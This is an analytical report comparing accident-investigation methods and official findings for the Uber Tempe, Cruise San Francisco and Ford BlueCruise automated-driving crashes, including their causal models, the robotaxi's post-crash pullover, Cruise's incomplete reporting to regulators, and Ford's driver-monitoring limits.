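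But AcciMap has no list of categories, so nothing in the procedure would prompt an analyst to look for such a rule. Its arrows also all look alike, so a reader could not tell from the diagram that the governor's encouragement made testing in Arizona more likely, whereas a change of label erased the history every time.

### STAMP-CAST

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP after an accident. A CAST analysis of the Tempe crash could go as follows.

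1. The analyst states a safety constraint, for example that the car must not drive into a space a person is about to enter.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, from lawmakers and regulators through Uber's managers and engineers to the operator, the driving software and the car. Each controller sends commands or rules downwards and receives feedback from below.
3. At each level, the analyst looks for constraints that nobody enforced, commands that were not carried out, and feedback that was missing or wrong.
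4. The analyst examines the context in which each controller acted and whether it had a mistaken picture of the thing it was controlling.
5. The analyst proposes changes to the control structure.

The driving software fits this scheme as a controller. CAST has a category for control algorithms whose design does not enforce a constraint, and the rule that discarded the history belongs there. The rule also gave the software an incorrect model of the road, in which a walking woman repeatedly appeared as a stationary object.

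The analyst can then move up a level to what Uber's engineers could have known. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, so the engineers had little warning from this record. Operators could use a tablet to report odd behaviour by the system, but while the car was moving, the tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. If a label kept changing without affecting how the car drove, an operator would have had nothing to report.

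Stanton and colleagues concluded from their CAST analysis that the failures at Tempe were mainly in control rather than feedback. The final report suggests that feedback also failed.

CAST's categories fit the detector's wrong label less well than they fit the rule about tracking history. The closest category is inadequate sensor operation, but the sensors worked, and the error came in interpreting their data. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open the general question of whether STAMP needs changes for systems "specified inductively rather than procedurally". An engineer can compare a written rule about tracking history with a safety constraint before any car goes on the road, but a learned detector has no such rule to read, only training examples and test results.

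*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) nevertheless recommends CAST for serious incidents with the most advanced AI systems. Analysts have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. STPA is a related method for finding hazards before an accident. Both methods use the same kind of control structure, so a developer that had done an STPA could begin an investigation quickly. However, investigators who reuse the developer's diagram of that structure may also inherit its omissions. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that an analysis is valid only within its chosen frame, and that a very detailed analysis can be mistaken for proof of safety.

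### Fault trees and FRAM

A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and works down through the events that produced it. An AND gate means that all the events below it had to occur, and an OR gate means that one was enough. The Tempe tree has three main branches: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, Volvo's emergency brake did not activate, and Vasquez intervened too late. Stanton and colleagues do not mention the software's labels when they describe the tree.

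The fault tree uses only AND gates because it represents an event that had already happened. But an AND gate implies that the event above it would not have occurred if any one of the events below it had been absent. The tree attributes Herzberg's choice of where to cross to a combination of drugs, brickwork that looked like a crossing, small unlit signs and a direct route to a homeless shelter. Nobody can show that she would have used the crosswalk if just one of these had been missing.

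The fault tree needs an OR gate joining the discarded history and the assumption that bicycles follow lanes, because either was enough to make the predicted path wrong. A tree with only AND gates would imply that correcting either problem would have prevented the crash.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) begins with how a system normally works. The analyst lists the system's functions, describes how each one's performance varies, and looks for ways ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident. Stanton and colleagues found 13 functions at Tempe, seven of which did not perform as needed for safe operation.

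FRAM suits the discarded history well, provided the analyst treats classifying an object and predicting its path as separate functions. Some variation in labels is normal and may do no harm when the object is a parked car, which the software can safely predict will stand still, but it is dangerous when the object is a person crossing the road. The analyst can use FRAM to show this without calling any part broken. However, FRAM does not cover regulators or government. Stanton also rates FRAM and STAMP-CAST, the two methods that best accommodate the software's behaviour, low for ease of use and high for the time they take.

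The remaining three methods were Bow-Tie, which shows threats and defences on either side of a hazardous event; STEP, a timeline of what each actor did; and EAST-BL, which maps networks of tasks, people and information.

### Whether different analysts would agree

A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same result with it. It is valid if it finds the influences that actually contributed to the accident. Stanton and colleagues call these arguably the most important methodological criteria, and say that little information about either is available for most of the eight methods.

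| Method | Evidence of reliability | Evidence of validity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault trees | High | High |
| HFACS | Medium | Medium |
| AcciMap | Medium | Medium |
| STAMP-CAST | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRAM | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Stanton's grades describe the amount of evidence and don't include rates of agreement, so they do not show how often two analysts would put the misclassification at Tempe in the same category. The medium grade for AcciMap also needs caution, because the paper says the method's lack of categories raises concerns about reliability, and it recommends further studies of both properties. The Tempe comparison could not supply that evidence because it did not have separate analysts repeat each analysis and compare their results.

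A fixed list of categories, like the one in HFACS, should make it easier for analysts to agree, but their agreement may not be useful. For example, they might all put the system's misclassifications of the pedestrian under "technological environment", and that would not lead them to the rule about tracking history.

### Modelling who was responsible

Placing a cause in a diagram does not show who should answer for it. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) propose a notation for recording responsibility. Each entry has the form "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks anything an AI-based system does. "Responsible" can have four meanings: having a task or duty, being a cause, being legally liable, or being morally responsible.

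The analyst first draws a diagram of who was supposed to do what, then tests each task with guidewords such as "missing", "late", "insufficient" and "overloaded". For Tempe, the analyst marks the driving system's collision warning as "late" and Uber's risk analysis as "insufficient". The driving system is causally responsible for the late warning, but it cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. This method handles the software better than HFACS does, because the analyst can treat the software as an actor without blaming it.

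The human entries are more debatable. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, which they think may not have been voluntary. They cite pressure to deliver and staff who felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. They mark Vasquez as morally accountable for poor monitoring and late intervention, citing the accident report and her guilty plea. They use "accountable" to mean that a person faces the reactions of the wider community, including blame. Her entry therefore partly reflects the blame she had already received, so it is not independent evidence that she deserved it. Ryan and colleagues accept that such judgements may be highly subjective.

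Ryan and colleagues describe the lost path information in their account of the crash, but the model includes it only as part of the driving system's late warning. To trace the loss to a person, an investigator would need an entry such as "engineer X decided what happens to the history when a label changes". Public documents do not name that engineer, so Uber appears as a single institution. Ryan and colleagues state that machine learning predicted objects' paths as well as classifying them. The NTSB does not say so, and who could have fixed the prediction depends partly on whether it came from training or from a written rule.

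### Modelling the crash with equations

A structural causal model represents each factor as a variable and uses equations to show which variables determine which others. An analyst can enter what happened, change one variable and recalculate, which makes the counterfactual test explicit. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) presents such a model of the Tempe crash with seven true-or-false variables.

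| Variable | True if |
| --- | --- |
| *U* | Uber influences its own software or Volvo's brake |
| *V* | Volvo's brake is enabled |
| *D* | The safety driver tries to change the car's path |
| *S* | Uber's software tries to change the path |
| *E* | Volvo's brake tries to change the path |
| *T* | The car takes evasive action |
| *P* | The car hits the pedestrian |

In the version where the driver can take over, as Vasquez could, the equations are:

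- *S* = *U*
- *E* = *V* if *U* is false, and *E* is false if *U* is true
- *T* = *S* or *E* or *D*
- *P* = not *T*

In the worked example, *U*, *V* and *D* are all false. Nothing changes the car's path, so *T* is false and the car hits the pedestrian. If *U* becomes true, *S* and *T* become true and the crash does not happen, so Uber was a cause. Changing *D* also prevents the crash, so the driver was also a cause.

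The paper compares this with a design in which the driver has no influence on the car. Changing *D* then makes no difference, so the driver cannot be a cause or be held accountable. According to the paper, keeping a human in the loop may appeal to companies because the manufacturer is then not clearly accountable when the system makes wrong decisions. Elish makes a similar argument about moral crumple zones.

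But the model does not match the crash. With *U* and *V* both false, the equations describe a car in which Uber had not switched off Volvo's brake and Volvo had not enabled it. In reality, Uber had switched it off. Setting *U* to true to represent this also makes *S* true, so Uber's software takes evasive action and the model predicts no crash. *U* determines both whether Uber switches off Volvo's brake and whether Uber's software takes evasive action, and these need separate variables. The model also leaves out time. Vasquez turned the wheel just before impact, and under the equations that would have been enough to save Herzberg.

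None of the seven variables represents the tracking history, but the method can accommodate it. The following extension is not in the paper. Let *L* mean that the software labels Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, *K* that it keeps her history when the label changes, and *F* that it assumes vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. If *R* means that it predicts her path correctly, then:

*R* = *L* or (*K* and not *F*)

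At Tempe, *L* and *K* were false and *F* was true, so *R* was false. Changing *L* alone makes *R* true, but changing *K* or *F* alone does not. By the simple counterfactual test, the wrong label caused the wrong prediction and neither design choice did, even though changing both choices would have corrected the prediction. The dead flower bed, with its absent gardener and dry tap, raised the same difficulty. Kacianka and Pretschner deal with such cases by using a more elaborate definition of cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In one version of it, the two design choices together count as a cause, and each is part of that cause.

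The equation also treats the lane assumption as strong enough to override any amount of history, a premise that a diagram could hide. The recorded data support this for only about one second of history. If the software had kept all the history since its first detection, it might have predicted a crossing. In that case the equation would be *R* = *L* or *K*, and the rule that discarded the history would pass the simple test on its own. Investigators could have checked this by running the recorded sensor data through that night's software with only this rule changed.

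## San Francisco, 2023: the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, two cars struck the same woman within three seconds, and the second, a Cruise robotaxi, then dragged her about 20 feet. Accounts of the crash differ on who was to blame, largely because they start and stop at different moments. Analysts of the Tempe crash, in which one car struck one person once, all studied the same few seconds.

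The second car was a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, operated by Cruise, a company about 79 percent owned by General Motors. It had no passengers and no safety driver. Contractors in Arizona could connect to it remotely, but nobody supervised it continuously. Most public information about the crash comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator, which included two reports the company had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car had done.

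### Two impacts in three seconds

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light on the way into Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table gives Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the robotaxi hit her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who re-examined both reports, read the first two speeds off one of Exponent's graphs.

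| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
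| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | | It moves off with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her, and fled.

Cruise's software correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, whereas Uber's never labelled Elaine Herzberg one. It tracked her as she crossed the robotaxi's lane, and what Exponent describes as a deep-learning prediction model forecast where she and the Nissan would go. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the two forecasts were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other, and the robotaxi kept its speed up.

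Within a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her as she tumbled over the car. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi finally braked because the software detected "occupied space" ahead, which it did not link to a person.

### Whether the robotaxi could have missed her

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is also when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman uses the same figure to argue that stopping in time was physically possible. Both conclusions are defensible, because the car could have stopped in time only by reacting the instant she landed.

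Neither of them calculated the effect of a slightly slower reaction, but the figures allow an estimate. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v₀* brakes *t* seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time. When it reaches the person, it still needs a distance of *v₀t* to stop, so it hits her at speed *v*, where *v*² = 2*av₀t* and *a* is the car's deceleration. The braking times Exponent used imply a deceleration of about 7 m/s². At 18.4 mph, a delay of 0.1 seconds leads to an impact at about 8 mph, and a delay of 0.2 seconds leads to one at about 11 mph. The robotaxi took just over half a second and hit her at 18.6 mph.

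Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to brake. Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison partway through. It accepted the car's confident prediction, made while speeding up towards the woman in its lane, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But it judged the car's late braking against human reaction times, although fast reactions are one of the industry's main arguments for automated driving.

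Koopman puts more weight on that early acceleration, when the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. A breach is debatable because the rule allows other action instead of slowing down. The physical effect is clearer. If the car had held 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would have been about 15 feet further back by then and moving much more slowly, and it would probably have had room to stop when she landed in front of it.

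### How a safe stop became a second injury

After a collision, the robotaxi's software estimated how serious the impact was and chose a manoeuvre to match, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from where its sensors had been tracking the object just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

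The software treated the collision as a side impact, so it ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the location as a proper stopping point. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

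Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that halts in traffic can cause another collision or block an ambulance, so pulling over is usually sensible. Koopman points out that, despite the name, nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal. Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets in San Francisco, and he suggests that this may have encouraged designs that got them out of the way quickly. That is a guess about motive, and neither commissioned report examines it.

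A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. About two seconds into the manoeuvre, a wheel lost traction because she was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds after that, the left rear wheel was so far out of step with the others that the software diagnosed a malfunction and stopped the car, still without recognising that a person was there. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

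Exponent named the car's mistaking the collision for a side impact as the "root cause" of this movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Both seem to pass the counterfactual test, since the car would apparently have stayed put without either one. The ranking is still reasonable for prevention, because correcting the map would have fixed one stretch of road, while a better estimate of where the car had been hit would help everywhere. Koopman instead looks for the cause in the design. He argues that because any fleet will have mapping and tracking errors, a car that may have hit a person should wait for a human to look before it moves. Remote staff connected to this car within about five seconds, but it was already dragging her by then. A rule to wait would have prevented the dragging despite both errors.

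Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As in the imagined case of the wheelchair user at dusk, the car did harm even though its parts worked. Machine learning's contribution to this second stage is harder to determine because Cruise blacked out most of the description of how the software judged collisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software located the impact with a trained model or with hand-written rules.

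### Where the incident begins and ends

In the hours after the crash, Cruise staff made several videos of it. One lasted four seconds and showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. A senior executive wanted to show it to regulators first, to "establish clear fault of human driver", though Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone did. The version Cruise played to reporters ended around the moment the robotaxi reached her. The full recording lasted 45 seconds and included the dragging.

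Each cut of the video was genuine footage, but each supports a different attribution of cause. A viewer who sees only the first impact will blame the Nissan's driver, whom the San Francisco police found "most at fault". A viewer who also sees the robotaxi hit the pedestrian may question its braking but will probably still think it was unlucky. Only a viewer who watches to the end has reason to ask how the software classifies collisions, who approved letting the car move off without human help, and why the map was wrong.

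Leaving out the Nissan is misleading too. The fire department's first statement described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle without mentioning the Nissan, and early news stories blamed Cruise for the whole crash. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, law professor Smith (2024) calls the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" as incomplete as Cruise's own first statement.

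Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened "but for a human hit-and-run driver", and added that this was only part of the story. The claim about the driver is true of the dragging as well as the first impact. But the woman would also have escaped the dragging if the robotaxi had stayed where it was. Her injuries could in principle show how much harm each stage did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that the pullover "may have caused" further injury, while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. Neither gives medical evidence that separates the harm done by the Nissan, the robotaxi's impact and the dragging.

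Koopman also starts the account earlier, when the robotaxi sped up while she was in front of it. He then goes further back, to Cruise's decision to take safety drivers out of its cars, which he considers premature. A person at the wheel might have slowed down on seeing her stranded in traffic, and would very probably have stopped the car from moving off. Someone can always propose an earlier start, so an investigator needs a reason for choosing one. For a safety investigation, a workable standard is to start early enough to include every decision someone could change to prevent a similar injury. The Nissan driver's actions belong in the account by that standard, but an account that covered only those actions would give Cruise's engineers nothing to change.

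### Who paid for the analyses

| | Quinn Emanuel | Exponent | Koopman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Cruise and two General Motors holding companies | Cruise | None; no outside funding |
| Question | What did Cruise tell officials and the media? | Why did the car hit her, and why did it move again? | What safety lessons do the two reports contain? |
| Evidence | More than 205,000 documents and 88 interviewees from Cruise | Logs, video, the car itself and Cruise's engineers | The published reports |
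| Main gap | Did not interview regulators or assess the cars' safety | Did not review Cruise's safety culture or overall safety systems | Could not see the blacked-out passages |

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent split the investigation, and neither examined who had approved the rule that let a car drive on after hitting someone, or what tests had supported it. The lawyers considered engineering outside their expertise, and the engineers had no mandate to examine management. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB did examine Uber's management, and listed what it found as the first contributing factor.

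Koopman took nearly all his facts from the two reports and disputes very few of them, but he selects and emphasizes different ones. For example, Cruise told federal regulators that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". Exponent's data show that the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before contact, and Koopman notes that the hard braking came afterwards. This information is in Exponent's report, but Exponent did not draw attention to it.

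Smith advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but almost nothing from General Motors, which was also its client. These are good reasons for caution, though the reports contain many findings that hurt Cruise. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact, and Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Even so, investigators can answer a client's questions candidly and leave out questions the client did not ask.

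### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer worked out from remote data that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company briefed government officials later that morning. While preparing for the meeting with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The video kept cutting out at the NHTSA meeting, so the officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

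Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. It then filed the written report that federal rules required within a day, but left out the dragging, although the instructions explicitly required it to describe events before, during and after the crash. It also left the dragging out of the ten-day report. Some staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought they had to report only the collision itself. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to.

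DMV officials say the video they saw at the 3 October meeting ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who were there say they played the full version, but one agrees with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which version was played. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video about ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour and said Cruise's silence about the dragging had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

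That delay mattered because every car with the same software might respond the same way. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and another executive decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The driverless cars stayed on the road for another three weeks, while the DMV lacked a fact it needed to decide whether to allow them there.

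The company's response also kept the investigators from interviewing two witnesses. Two remote operators had told a Cruise interviewer about the crash in October. One described seeing and hearing the bumps, and the other saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about the operators only after Cruise had laid off 24 percent of its staff in December. One declined an interview and the other never replied.

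Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had paid to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted to filing a false report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a deal to avoid prosecution, so no court tested it, and it does not identify which employees had that intent, but it contradicts Quinn Emanuel's finding. Prosecutors counted the Quinn Emanuel inquiry in Cruise's favour because the company had published the results and shared evidence the government could not otherwise have obtained.

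### The recall and the end of the robotaxi business

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the driving software in 950 cars. The recall notice defined the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should have stayed still. Cruise told NHTSA that an update would have kept the car stationary after its first stop on 2 October. The defect did not include the late braking or the planning software's failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. Exponent had not yet identified that failure as a contributing factor.

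The later penalties concerned Cruise's reporting of the crash rather than the car's driving. Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of closer oversight under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had opened a separate defect investigation in October 2023, covering this crash and three other incidents with pedestrians. That investigation was still open when NHTSA announced the order.

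Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed testing in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas in 2024. That December, General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into its own driver-assistance programme.

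## San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: two Ford crashes under hands-free driving

Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, the Fords in two fatal crashes in early 2024 each had a driver who was responsible for watching the road. On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, and on 3 March in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at more than 70 mph. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, and in each crash neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

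BlueCruise is partial automation (Level 2). It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane. On highways that Ford has mapped and approved, the driver can let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph but must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The official account of both crashes is NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

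| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Vehicle hit | Honda CR-V, stopped in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra, stopped in the left lane behind a Toyota Prius |
| People killed | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
| Ford's driver | Aged 44, no sign of intoxication | Aged 23, estimated blood alcohol 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL |
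| Recorded gaze, last 5 seconds | Mostly on the central screen | On the windscreen throughout |
| Recorded state of driver | Attentive | Attentive |

### How much time the drivers had

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver alternated between looking at the screen, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Nobody has established why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

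The Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was over the legal limit of 0.08 g/dL, and she had also used cannabis. The car photographed her two seconds before impact, facing forward with her eyes open and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never got the phone or interviewed her.

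She also had less time. At her speed, the shape of the road gave her a view of the Elantra for about five seconds, but a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The Ford's sensor log does not show when the Genesis swerved, because the log starts two seconds before impact, when the Genesis had already moved over. If she had only those two seconds, then by this report's calculation she was 209 feet away and needed about 170 feet to stop with full braking, which would have left her 0.4 seconds to react. The NTSB's finding that she had "adequate opportunity" to respond is therefore easier to accept for a driver going 45 mph than for one going 71 mph.

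### What the camera system counted as attention

Ford's monitoring system treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Any glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road added up to one second. Each restarted the timer, although they were too short for him to recognise a stopped car.

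He had received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The glance that led to the first alert must have begun before those 30 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The Ford driver's brief glances would not have cleared the warning under that rule. It is less certain that a warning would have saved the Honda's driver, since the Ford driver had already gone back to looking at the screen after two warnings.

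In Philadelphia the system gave one alert, 26 seconds before impact. Investigators wanted to find out why it gave no more, so in November 2024 they put a stand-in driver in another 2022 Mach-E and matched his position to the photograph. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly recorded that he was looking towards the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera could not see an object held above the wheel. The test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but it does not show whether she did.

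The two failures need different repairs. A learned component usually estimates where someone is looking from an image of their face, though the NTSB does not say how Ford built its version. In San Antonio the gaze reading seems to have worked, since the system registered each glance at the screen, and the problem was a timing rule that did not account for the pattern of glances. In Philadelphia the gaze reading was probably wrong, so a better timing rule would not have helped.

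### Why the cars did not brake

Two systems could have slowed the cars: the adaptive cruise control and the automatic emergency braking.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not cover a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford. Ford wanted to avoid false alarms, as Uber had with its one-second braking delay. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control would not have braked even if it had detected the stopped vehicles perfectly. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

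Emergency braking is a separate system, and both cars had it switched on. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. The Philadelphia car recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle registered ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet away and about 15 feet to the right, probably the Genesis |
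| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet away, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 26 feet away, confidence 0 |
| 0 | The same, with a request for a collision warning |

The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone. A lower confidence threshold would have made little difference, because even if the car had braked at 1 g the moment it first registered the Elantra, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph. The bigger problem was that the car registered nothing in the second before that, and the investigators could not explain why. The car saved only one picture per second, at 120 by 160 pixels.

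Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at highway speed. When Ford built these cars, the safety-rating tests of emergency braking against a stopped car went up to only 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking for one at up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked as early as the standard requires at 62 mph. According to the crash data it cites, that lower speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to under 1 percent.

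Much less is known about the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about it. Other data show that emergency braking was on but sent no braking command. They don't show whether the radar or camera ever detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. The investigators never found out why the module recorded nothing.

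Ford therefore allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph in a car whose cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles when it was travelling above 65 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, avoiding a stopped car at night depended on an emergency brake that Ford did not expect to work and on a driver whose attention the car measured badly.

### The two probable causes

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
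| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable cause | The driver's failure to respond | The driver's failure to respond |
| Reasons given for it | Distraction, overreliance on automation, disengagement from driving | Alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis; distraction; overreliance on automation and misuse of it |
| Contributing factors | The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's poor integration of speed control |

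In San Antonio, the NTSB attributed the failure to "distraction, likely from the in-vehicle navigation system, stemming from overreliance" on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also cited alcohol and "overreliance on and misuse of" the system.

The NTSB uses "overreliance" to mean operating an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in conditions it was not designed for. The term combines a human cause and a design cause, because how much reliance is too much depends on what the system can do. The driver decides to look at the screen, but his car has steered itself without trouble many times before, gives no warning that it will not respond to a stopped vehicle at this speed, and counts a glance of a fifth of a second as looking at the road. The words "stemming from" place the automation before the distraction in the chain of causes. Even so, overreliance is something a driver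 does, so the probable cause on its own describes the driver's part and not Ford's.

The evidence for overreliance is stronger in San Antonio. The driver had owned the car since it was new, had covered nearly 12,000 miles in it, and kept returning to the screen. In Philadelphia, the investigators got no information about how well the driver knew BlueCruise, yet they say later in the report that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash. Drunk drivers using phones also hit stopped cars when they have no automation to rely on. As evidence of the Philadelphia driver's overreliance, the NTSB cited an earlier alert she had received and the position of the phone, which it took as a way of avoiding further alerts. That is a plausible guess about her intentions, but still a guess.

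Several studies of other drivers cited by the NTSB give some support, having found that people do more things unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, when a car is steering itself. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy said that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids its lane-centring because "I will get distracted".

The NTSB lists contributing factors inconsistently across the two crashes. Neither Ford responded to the stopped vehicle, but the NTSB lists this as a factor only for San Antonio, where the sensor data are missing. It may have omitted this factor for Philadelphia because it concluded that the safety systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph, which makes speed the more basic problem. Neither statement mentions the driver monitoring, although the NTSB criticises it in three of the report's findings.

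### How speed control became a contributing factor

The Mach-E's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The function is optional, and BlueCruise works without it. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, where the function would have limited the car to 65.

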